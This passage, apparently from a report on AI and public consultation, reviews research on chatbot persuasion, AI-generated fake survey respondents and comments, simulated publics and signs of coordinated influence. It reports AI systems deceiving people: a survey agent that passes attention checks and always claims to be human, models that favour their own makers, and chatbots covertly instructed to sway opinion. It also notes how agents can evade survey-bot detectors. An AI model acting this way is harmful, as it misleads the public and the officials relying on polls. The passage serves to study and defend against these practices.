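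The formula gives the tenth conversation the same effect as the first, which is unlikely once the tenant has heard all the arguments. It also leaves out friends, newspapers and rival chatbots that might pull him the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs research. The eight-week experiment is somewhat reassuring about persuasion that a chatbot slips into other topics, but it doesn't settle what would happen to people who regularly ask a slanted chatbot about politics.

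### Influence without instructions to persuade

A chatbot can influence people without being given secret instructions. In Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues' *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people in Britain rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then spoke aloud for up to 12 minutes with either a version of GPT-4o that had no assigned position or one told to maintain one of the two positions, but not to persuade anyone. A control group only recorded their own views.

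Compared with the control group, people whose chatbot had no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Those whose chatbot maintained that position moved 0.96 points towards it, and those whose chatbot maintained the opposite position moved 0.38 points towards "too far". The shift without an assigned position would be 3.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, similar to the effect of the pro-Harris chatbot on likely Trump voters.

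This complicates the disclosure condition, because an auditor reading this version's instructions would have found no position to disclose. The slant presumably came from the model's training, or from one side having better-known arguments, as the researchers acknowledge. If better arguments moved people, their new opinions may be as sound as any others. The study covered one subject and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, so it can't show how common such shifts are.

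A chatbot's slant can also affect opinions of a policy indirectly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), one chatbot favoured firm moral rules and another favoured whatever brought the best overall results. Each moved its users towards its own view. The increased attachment to rules was associated with more negative responses to all the social policies the researchers asked about, while the increased concern for results had no clear effect on policy views. A resident could therefore turn against the city's plan after conversations that never mentioned housing benefit, and checking the chatbot's answers about the plan would not reveal this influence.

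### Writing assistants

AI can also affect people's opinions when they use it to write rather than to discuss politics. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant had affected the opinions in the posts, and a survey afterwards found that the writers' own opinions had also shifted.

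A slanted assistant that drafts a resident's comment for the city's consultation could therefore also shift her answer to the council's poll.

The comment could also misrepresent a resident whose opinion had not changed. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about political issues with and without help from one of three leading AI models, and readers rated the results. The AI help distorted readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions. The researchers used the ratings to train software that steers an AI model towards text that preserves the writer's position. A council could reduce this problem more cheaply by asking each resident to tick "support", "oppose" or "unsure" beside her comment.

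### Whether users notice and whether warnings help

*Reactive Writers* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that users often fail to notice a writing assistant's influence. In the voice study, participants found the chatbot about equally persuasive whichever position it had, although it changed some groups' opinions much more than others'. Participants rated conversations as more persuasive when the chatbot flattered them or avoided challenging them, but those conversations did not change their opinions more. A pollster would therefore learn very little by asking the tenant whether the chatbot had influenced him.

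Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not help either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Warning people about possible manipulation seems to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. All the participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their view on a political question.

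The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The true reduction in persuasion may be larger, because the chatbot nearly always argued against a participant's first answer, and some people with extreme first answers would have given a more moderate one the second time anyway. A warning can't prevent that part of the change, so it must have removed more than half of the rest.

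In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This reduced the chatbot's effect no more than the general warning did, so a council might not need to describe its instructions in detail to make residents wary. It would still need to describe them to satisfy the disclosure condition, since residents who know only that chatbots can be biased can't tell in which direction to correct. About half of the effect remained after the warning, so disclosure alone would not remove it from the city's poll.

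Warnings do harm if they also make people resist good arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic questions with ChatGPT. All of them disagreed with the consensus among academic economists, and the researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of that consensus while remaining truthful. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first suggested that it was biased against the participant's party. If the economists were right, this suggestion helped people hold on to mistaken views. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, but they did not test whether it makes people better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

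### Slant in chatbots' answers about AI

Companies that build chatbots have an interest in what the public thinks of AI, so the slant in their chatbots' answers about AI is worth checking separately. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other language models, which were not told who had made the model being tested, scored how favourable each answer was.

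Some models are more positive about everything, and some stories are worse than others. To allow for this, Finke and Casper fitted the equation

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θχ + error,

where χ is ½ if the story is about the company that made the model and −½ if it is about another company. The first five terms absorb general differences between models, stories, judges and ways of asking. What remains is θ, the extra favour that a company's models show to their own maker. A θ of 1 would mean that they are always as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about its competitors.

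| Company | θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own makers, but there was no evidence that the other three companies' models did. If one of those four companies supplied a city's system, a resident who asked the same company's model about a scandal there might therefore get a milder answer.

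The audit doesn't reveal the cause. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, perhaps by using text written by its own staff. Finke and Casper also consider that a model might develop the tendency by itself. At all four companies with a significant result, the newest model was the least partial. That could be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

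A model can be slanted towards AI as a whole even when θ is zero. If a company's models played down every AI scandal equally, whoever was responsible, the equation would treat this as a general difference between models, and θ would still be zero. Detecting this slant requires comparing AI with something else.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) made such comparisons with 11 models in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They first asked the models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. This alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how often good advice would mention AI.

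As a firmer test, the researchers compared the models' salary estimates for 2,004 American jobs, half of them in AI, with official records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers changed only the job title to one related to AI, the estimate rose by about 10%, although the real difference between matched jobs was under 3%. The models also overestimated how many people complete AI courses relative to other computing courses. The bias was in the same direction for all 11 models on both salaries and courses.

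### From slanted answers to opinions about AI

These audits measured what the models wrote, not how it affected readers. A slanted answer can change the opinion a poll measures only if people ask the question, believe the answer and connect it to the poll's topic. A student who hears from a chatbot that AI jobs pay well may choose a different degree and still object to an AI system deciding her mother's housing benefit. The eight-week experiment shows that the effect of a chatbot's instructions can weaken considerably before it reaches users' opinions.

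Some evidence supports parts of this chain. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, favourable messages about AI's environmental effects changed support for regulation, but participants read prepared messages rather than talking to a chatbot. Costello and colleagues found that participants trusted AI more after talking to a chatbot about conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on a scale from 1 to 7 when the chatbot had promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it had argued against it. Using a chatbot may therefore improve people's opinion of AI even when the conversation is about something else and the chatbot is misleading them. But without a control group, the researchers can't rule out that some of the increase would have happened anyway.

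Of these experiments, *DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring the whole effect. It randomly assigned people to discuss either policy proposals or travel with a chatbot. It then compared their changes of opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens had discussed the same proposals with one another. Six of its twelve topics concerned how chatbots should interact with people. The researchers included the travel chats partly because merely using a chatbot might change someone's view of AI.

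This design isolates the effect of discussing a proposal. If using a chatbot makes people more favourable to AI whatever the subject, opinions will shift in both groups and the comparison won't show the change. The design also doesn't vary how favourable a model is to AI, so it can't establish whether the kind of slant measured by Finke and Casper or Trabelsi and colleagues affects users.

No published experiment appears to have done that. The city could run one by randomly giving residents a standard chatbot, a version adjusted until it passed both audits, or no chatbot, then asking all of them about the housing-benefit plan two months later. Comparing the two chatbot groups would show the effect of the slant, and comparing the adjusted-chatbot group with the no-chatbot group would show the effect of using a chatbot at all.

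If the slant moved support by 1.3 points, as the covert instructions did in the earlier calculation, an experiment with a single yes-or-no question would need about 22,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Asking the same people before and after, on a finer scale, would reduce that number considerably. The city's poll of 1,000 could not detect a shift that small.

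## Invented respondents, commenters and simulated publics

Even when a chatbot is slanted, real residents still answer the city's poll. The contractor who wants to sell the system could bypass them by having software complete the poll 250 times. Whether this would work depends on how well the software passes for a person and how the pollster finds respondents.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent on 20 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and people who aren't reading. The agent ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. It took each check 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. That rate covers only the attention checks, not all 43,800 answers Westwood evaluated. When asked whether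 it was a person or a language model, the agent always answered as a person would.

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 invented answers, depending on the poll, would have reversed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The numbers are small because the race was close. If one candidate leads by a point in a poll of 1,600 people, 16 responses separate the two, and 17 invented ones reverse the order. A lead that small is within the margin of error, so a careful reader wouldn't have treated it as a prediction. Giving the other candidate a lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 invented answers.

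The city's headline figure is much harder to overturn. Supporters lead by 240 responses, so the contractor would have to invent 241 opponents to reverse the result. Inventing 30 supporters would raise support only from 62% to 63.1%. But the poll includes only about 100 housing-benefit claimants, of whom 26 support the plan and 74 oppose it. Adding 49 invented claimants who support the plan would produce a majority in favour among the people it affects most, while raising total support by less than two percentage points.

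### How many respondents are software

Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many are taking surveys. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten recruitment platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, their detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from older, scripted bots. When the researchers had AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures.

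The recruitment platform Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The absence of false alarms in a sample of that size is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. The trial used only five AI systems, and an agent designed to evade this detector might do better. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody can verify the result, because the company has not let outside researchers use the detector.

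Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, similarly complain that Westwood has not released his agent's code. They mainly argue that passing the checks in one survey is different from going undetected in a managed panel. Panel companies track each member's identity, device and answers across many surveys, so an agent would need a believable history as well as believable answers. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply in May 2026. Gordon, one of the reply's co-authors, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company.

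The argument about panels is sound, but it applies only if the city uses a panel. If anyone can open the poll from a link on the council's website, the city has no membership history to check.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another field study, found many more suspicious responses. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI agents, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Only 2.4% of people who took the tests in person failed. If real people online failed at the same rate, agents would make up roughly 4% to 40% of respondents. That assumption is doubtful, because someone rushing through a survey for money may fail a test that a supervised person would pass.

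Real people who get help from a chatbot might fail as well. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly saw clear signs of AI use, in up to 45% of submissions. One sign was the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, puts reported AI use at close to a third in paid online tasks that involve a lot of writing.

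A resident who has a chatbot tidy up her reasons for opposing the city's plan is still expressing her own opposition. But if she lets the chatbot choose between "support" and "oppose", the poll records its answer as hers, and checking that she is a real person will not reveal the problem.

### People who answer dishonestly

Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes false answers in a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 Americans, recruited through online sources that let people volunteer for polls. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had recently received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. Altogether,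 18% gave at least one false answer to questions of this kind.

Such respondents tend to say yes to whatever a survey asks, so in the city they would probably inflate support for the AI system even if nobody was campaigning for it. They may also claim to belong to particular groups to qualify for paid surveys. Suppose 90 people in the city's poll falsely say they claim housing benefit, and all of them tick "support". Only 26 of the 100 real claimants support the plan, but the poll would show support among claimants as 116 out of 190, or 61%. The council would wrongly conclude that claimants agree with everyone else.

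Mercer compared three ways to remove bogus respondents. Before screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which almost no honest person would do. Removing people who had claimed impossible things reduced this to 1%, and a commercial screening service reduced it to 2%. Keeping only people whose name and address matched a record of registered voters raised it to 12%. Many honest people had refused to give their details, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, perhaps someone else's. An identity check in the city could fail in the same way, by driving away cautious claimants and keeping people willing to use another person's name.

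All three methods also made one estimate worse. The survey overstated support for the Democratic candidate in the 2024 election, and removing bogus respondents increased this error because they tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump.

Questions about impossible experiences catch careless people but not a capable agent. Westwood's agent never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that AI-text detectors easily spotted simple uses of a chatbot but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Those agents still left traces in how they behaved across a survey. Combining several traces raised average accuracy by 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers warn that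 users can suppress individual traces by changing the agent's instructions.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents that operate a web browser often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that were not meant for them. The paper therefore recommends asking respondents about AI use and giving them explicit instructions, along with tracking their keystrokes. The questions would cost a city almost nothing to add to a survey, but the tracking might alarm a benefits claimant who already thinks the benefits office is watching her.

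### Recruitment by post

A pollster can avoid much of this problem by choosing the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. Pew Research Center mails letters to randomly drawn home addresses. In Pew's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, compares what a fraudster could earn from each kind of survey. Five automated accounts that each completed 200 one-dollar volunteer surveys a day would bring in $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, so cheating would earn at most $22 a month.

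This comparison explains why people who cheat for survey fees prefer open polls. The contractor, however, wants a city contract and would happily pay to take part. He can't volunteer, because the pollster chooses which addresses to contact. Suppose the city has 200,000 addresses and the pollster writes to 5,000 of them at random. Each address has a 2.5% chance of being chosen, so the contractor would need to control about 1,200 addresses to expect 30 letters. Westwood also thinks that samples drawn from addresses are likely to be immune.

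Random selection does not guarantee an accurate result. Kennedy says that some randomly sampled polls in recent elections were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly. Enns and Marshall argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (2026) that a random sample is no longer enough reason to trust a survey. They work for Verasight, which conducts surveys with and without random samples, so they have a commercial interest in the question. Pew likewise has an interest in defending its own method. A person who receives a letter can also ask a chatbot what to answer. Contacting people by post protects the city against one person posing as many, but a claimant may worry that the pollster knows her address.

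### Fake comments in public consultations

Public consultations don't sample respondents, and anyone may comment as often as the system allows. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake, the New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted 8.5 million comments for repeal, using real people's names without their permission. A 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

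Many of the 2017 comments repeated the same sentences, which made them easier to recognise, but language models can write a different comment each time. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments to a consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who later tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the officials what he had done so that they could discard his comments.

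Covert campaigns have since used language models on social media. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that posed as conservatives and used AI to reply to real users' posts about American elections.

The wording of a comment does not reliably show whether its author exists. Two hundred tenants who sign the same letter from their union are real people, and so are 200 who have a chatbot write the letter for them. A council could write to a random sample of commenters and ask whether they sent the comments in their names. If 100 of 400 people who reply say they did not, about a quarter of the comments from people the council can reach are fake, give or take four percentage points. Invented people will not reply, so the council would have to investigate unanswered letters separately.

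### Chinese accounts and American data centres

The best-documented recent campaign about AI opposed it. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. About 200 of them had posted "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy, according to X's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. The posts said that data centres raised household electricity prices and strained the grid.

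Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described similar activity. The company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators posed as Americans and generated comments and images about electricity costs. OpenAI thinks the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. Most of the posts it found attracted little or no visible reaction, and it found no evidence that they had spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

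These reports may partly describe the same accounts. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, the researcher Renée DiResta writes that OpenAI seems to have exposed some of the network that X later announced. She also lists details X left out, including how much engagement the 200 accounts received and what the other 199,800 were doing.

Darren Linvill, who had studied the 686 election accounts, searched for the bots X had blamed. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found at least 59, whose 90 posts all dated from January and had received no engagement. He concluded that no real people had seen the posts. Zero engagement doesn't strictly prove that, since people can read a post without reacting to it, and the other accounts X identified may have received some engagement. But DiResta describes a similar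 pattern in six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 received no likes.

The accounts are therefore a poor explanation for real opposition. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 percentage points between February and July 2026. Fake accounts on X can't answer for the respondents, so they could have raised the figure only by influencing them. The posts that Linvill found came before the first survey, so they can't easily explain a rise that followed it. The rise also represents more than 30 million American adults, or over 150,000 for each of the 200 accounts.

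Some people with a stake in data centres have nevertheless blamed China for the opposition. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes pro-AI groups that attributed a barrage of hostile messages to bots. News Talk 1090 WKBZ-AM's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) reports that House Republicans asked the Trump administration to investigate, while some local groups and officials demanded concrete evidence of interference. DiResta warns against using the network as an excuse to dismiss genuine opposition, and compares this with the mistake some on the American left made about "Russian bots" after 2016. A council that dismissed real objections because a few fake accounts had repeated them would misrepresent the public as badly as the fake accounts did.

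The accounts' arguments also need to be assessed separately, because some of the posts linked to genuine news stories about electricity auctions. A reader who then worried about her bill may still have been correctly informed about electricity prices, even though she was deceived about who was speaking to her.

### Covert campaigns in favour of AI

None of these investigations reports a covert network that promotes data centres. This is weak evidence that no such network exists, because the companies with the best access to the records have a stake in the debate. OpenAI needs data centres to run its models, and its report covers only operations that criticised American technology or the company itself. DiResta notes that X also has a stake, and that platforms used to give such data to outside researchers who had none.

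Companies have secretly bought public support before, as the broadband industry did in 2017. X could apply the same standard to both sides by searching its 200,000 accounts for posts that praise data centres as well as posts that attack them, and letting outsiders check the count. AI companies could do the same with accounts that use their models to write comments for a consultation. Until someone runs these searches, there will be better evidence of covert opposition than of covert support, whichever is more common.

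### Simulated publics

Software can also stand in for the public openly. In *silicon sampling*, researchers describe a person to a language model and ask how that person would answer a survey. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, used this method to collect 4,000 simulated responses about a proposed data centre for about $36. They see it as a way to learn about local concerns before a developer has committed to a site.

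The simulated residents had ages, incomes and other characteristics drawn from census figures for two American counties. Taylor County in Texas has one of the world's largest data centres, and Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest concentration of them. The table shows the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 alongside those from a 2025 Heatmap News national poll of real voters.

| Respondents | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
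|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Taylor County | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Simulated, Loudoun County | 10% | about 75% | 15% |
| Real voters, national | 44% | not offered | 42% |

Wu and colleagues caution that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the simulation offered a neutral option and covered particular counties. Even so, opposition of 2% is hard to believe. About 95% of the simulated Taylor County residents who took a side were in favour, compared with 51% of the real voters. And although 97% of the simulated residents said they were worried about the environment, nearly all of them were in favour or neutral.

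The results also depended on which company's model was used, so a council could change the apparent public opinion by switching supplier. For the same county, 20% of GPT-5's simulated residents expected a positive economic effect, compared with 91% of those simulated by Alibaba's Qwen. The share who did not trust the government to regulate the project was 40% with GPT-5 and almost zero with Qwen.

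Real survey data can show how far to trust such a forecast. Wu and colleagues propose a method called *conformal prediction*, though they lacked the money to carry it out. The researcher first takes questions that real people have already answered and records the model's error on each one,

s = |y − ŷ|,

where y is the real percentage and ŷ is the simulated one. A new forecast then gets the range ŷ ± q, where q is large enough to cover most of the past errors. Suppose the city has real answers to 19 earlier questions. For a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, q is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors. If that error is 20 points and the model predicts 62% support for the housing-benefit plan, the range runs from 42% to 82%.

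The guarantee holds only if the new question resembles the old ones. Nineteen questions about parking and libraries may reveal little about how well a model predicts opinions of an AI system the city has never used. Opinions can also change after a model's training ends. Training data from before spring 2026 would contain no direct evidence of the 12-point rise in opposition to data centres.

Simulated respondents also make systematic errors. Kennedy says studies have found that the simulations stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) compared three models' answers with those of real respondents to a large American election survey. On sensitive subjects, the models leaned towards socially approved answers more than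 the real respondents did. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the simulated person directly, reduced the bias in some models, but most of the improvements did not extend reliably to other questions.

Simulating respondents therefore does not avoid preference falsification. Fear of the benefits office doesn't distort a model's answers, but they may still be skewed toward what sounds respectable. Chapala and colleagues also found that a simulated person's description affected the answers mainly through ideology and party. The descriptions did not include whether the person received benefits. If the same pattern held in the city, a simulated claimant and a simulated homeowner who voted for the same party might give similar answers, although real claimants and homeowners disagree sharply about the plan.

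### Why a prediction cannot give consent

Better models may remove many of these errors, but correctly predicting that people would agree to something doesn't mean they have agreed. A man who correctly guesses that his neighbour would lend him her car still doesn't have her permission to take it. Similarly, suppose a model predicts 62% support and a well-run poll of real residents later finds exactly 62%. Before that poll, the council would have had an accurate forecast, but no resident would have given their agreement.

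The residents whose views the simulation forecasts may never have heard of the plan. None of them had a chance to reject it, to attach a condition, such as having an official review every refused claim, or to change their minds after talking to someone the system had treated badly.

The council could still use a simulation before it consults anyone. It might reveal a confusing question, or an objection that officials had missed and could then put to real residents. But if the simulation forecast 38% support, opponents could not cite that as proof that residents had rejected the plan either.

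## Statistical signs that agreement has been manufactured

Agreement is evidence only to the extent that people formed their judgements independently. Suppose 10,000 residents comment on the housing-benefit plan and 9,000 of them write that it will get claims paid faster. The council has strong evidence for this if each of the 9,000 studied the trial results and reached that conclusion alone, but if they all took the idea from one chatbot, their agreement shows little beyond what the chatbot told them.

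A shared source can leave statistical traces in comments and polls. Ordinary campaigns and real consensus leave many of the same traces.

### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

Survey researchers met this problem long before chatbots existed. Interviewing 100 people on one street tells a pollster less about a city than interviewing 100 people scattered across it, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* to measure the loss:

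effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of opinions and ρ is the average correlation between them due to a shared source. The average of n independent opinions has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one opinion. Correlation raises this to σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The effective number is how many independent opinions would give an average with that same variance.

For 10,000 comments with a ρ of 0.01, the formula gives an effective number of 10,000 divided by 100.99, or about 99. Nobody reading the comments would notice such a weak correlation. Collecting more comments barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. A million comments at the same ρ would count as just under 100 independent ones.

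The formula assumes that all the opinions have the same weight and variance, and that every pair is about equally correlated. The last assumption often fails. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 comments copy one letter and the other 9,000 are independent. The average correlation is again about 0.01, so the formula again gives 99. But an official who counted the letter once would have 9,001 independent comments. Counting the letter once is a way to weigh evidence, and the 1,000 people who sent it would still have 1,000 votes.

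The correlation must also come from the shared source, not from shared experience. If 1,000 claimants complain about late payments because their payments were late, the council should not discount their agreement. The formula measures only precision, so the council cannot use it to detect whether a shared source was slanted.

Kohli could estimate ρ because the questions had reference answers. Nine AI models from seven model families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 AI judges in an e-commerce project and found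 they were worth about 2.6 independent ones. People aren't fully independent either, but Kohli estimates that human panels were worth about twice as many votes as the AI panel.

The council has no correct answers against which to check opinions about its plan, so it cannot calculate ρ from shared mistakes and has to look for less direct signs.

### Timing and wording of comments

Researchers who look for coordinated accounts rarely know which ones are coordinated, which makes their methods hard to test. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding fictional campaigns, written by a language model, to real posts from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then checked how well several measures separated the campaign channels from the genuine ones.

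*Synchronised timing* is the simplest sign. The measure compares how often two channels post within the same two minutes with what their usual activity predicts. It worked well on campaigns whose channels posted almost simultaneously, but did about as well as chance on the others. Genuine channels can also be very quick, with about one in ten ordinary forwarded posts following the original within roughly two minutes. In the city, a union that emails its members at noon could set off a burst of sincere comments from them.

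*Near-identical arguments in varied wording* are harder to spot by eye. Software can convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two posts making the same point get similar numbers even if they share no words. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set this measure to catch 80% of the campaign channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels for campaigns that posted their message often, but 16.6% for one campaign that posted less often. At the higher rate, with ten campaign channels among 195 genuine ones, it would flag 8 campaign channels and about 32 genuine ones.

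The false alarms were also uneven across groups. In the quiet campaign, the software flagged 27% of the genuine channels aligned with Iran, 16% of the pro-Russian ones, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were very small, so these rates are rough. Channels that repeated the same news agencies or official outlets as each other were most likely to be wrongly flagged. A council using such software might wrongly flag a tenants' association whose members all quote its newsletter.

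*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives other innocent causes of aligned activity, such as viral trends and shared identity. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research showing that coordinated accounts now imitate the habits of genuine communities, which makes the two increasingly hard to tell apart.

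*Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding, Han and Wang, 2026) reports an F1 score of 87.3% for a detector that looks for causal links between accounts. F1 combines the share of coordinated accounts that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. It does not show how likely the detector is to flag a genuine commenter as coordinated.

### Patterns in opinion polls

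*Shrinking differences between groups whose interests differ* may mean that one source is influencing everyone. In the city, 66% of other residents and 26% of claimants support the plan, a gap of 40 points. If the gap fell to 10 points within a few months without any change to the plan, the council should ask why. A small fall could be due to chance, because with only 100 claimants in each poll, the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 13 points.

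Good discussion can also narrow the gap between groups' opinions. *DeliberationBench* re-examined four American deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material and questioned experts. The average difference between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the overall spread of opinion narrowed. A shrinking gap is therefore very weak evidence of manipulation by itself, but it is a reason to find out what people have been hearing.

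*A gap between public and anonymous answers* is much better supported by evidence, notably by list experiments on support for authoritarian regimes, even allowing for artificial deflation in their estimates. The council can look for this gap by comparing signed comments with a confidential poll of the same people. However, a gap can arise without an organiser, because people may be embarrassed to share their views publicly, and covert persuasion may leave no gap.

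A pollster who suspects covert influence can check whether *opinion follows exposure more closely than personal stakes*. In the version of the city's poll with a secretly instructed chatbot, 80% of its users supported the plan, compared with 54% of everyone else. That 26-point gap is smaller than the 40-point gap between claimants and other residents, so opinion would still follow stakes more closely. If the gap between chatbot users and everyone else were the larger one, the pollster would have reason to examine the chatbot. The best available evidence for this sign is indirect. *Reactive Writers* found that the topics an AI writing assistant suggested strongly predicted what appeared in people's essays, even after allowing for text they had accepted word for word, but it did not compare this with the effect of personal stakes.

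People's opinions can also affect what they are exposed to, and a chatbot may adapt to its user. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's opinions barely changed when they debated with a chatbot, while the chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points on the rating scale. If a pollster finds that residents agree with their chatbots, the residents may have influenced the chatbots rather than the reverse. The pollster could settle this by randomly assigning the chatbot or by measuring opinions before anyone used it.

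*Abrupt shifts with no event behind them* are easy to measure but hard to interpret. Two honest polls of 1,000 people in a city with steady 62% support will differ by more than about 4 points one time in twenty. A council that polled every month for five years would see about three such jumps by chance. Larger shifts need an explanation, but analysts may not know about every event. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the Telegram channels posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, roughly ten times the usual number, and anyone could find the cause. But if the benefits office sent 300 tenants the wrong letter, the news might spread through an estate for a week before an analyst heard of it.

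The last sign is *support that people cannot explain*. A pollster can ask supporters and opponents for their main reason and compare how many in each group can give one. Many people will fail for innocent reasons, such as trusting a union or party that has studied the plan, or having had no settled view before the pollster called. The sign can also miss manipulation, because the AI systems in the persuasion experiments worked mainly by supplying many factual claims. A tenant persuaded by a slanted chatbot might explain his support better than his neighbours could. The question is therefore more useful for finding uninformed support than manufactured support.

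### The warning about AI swarms

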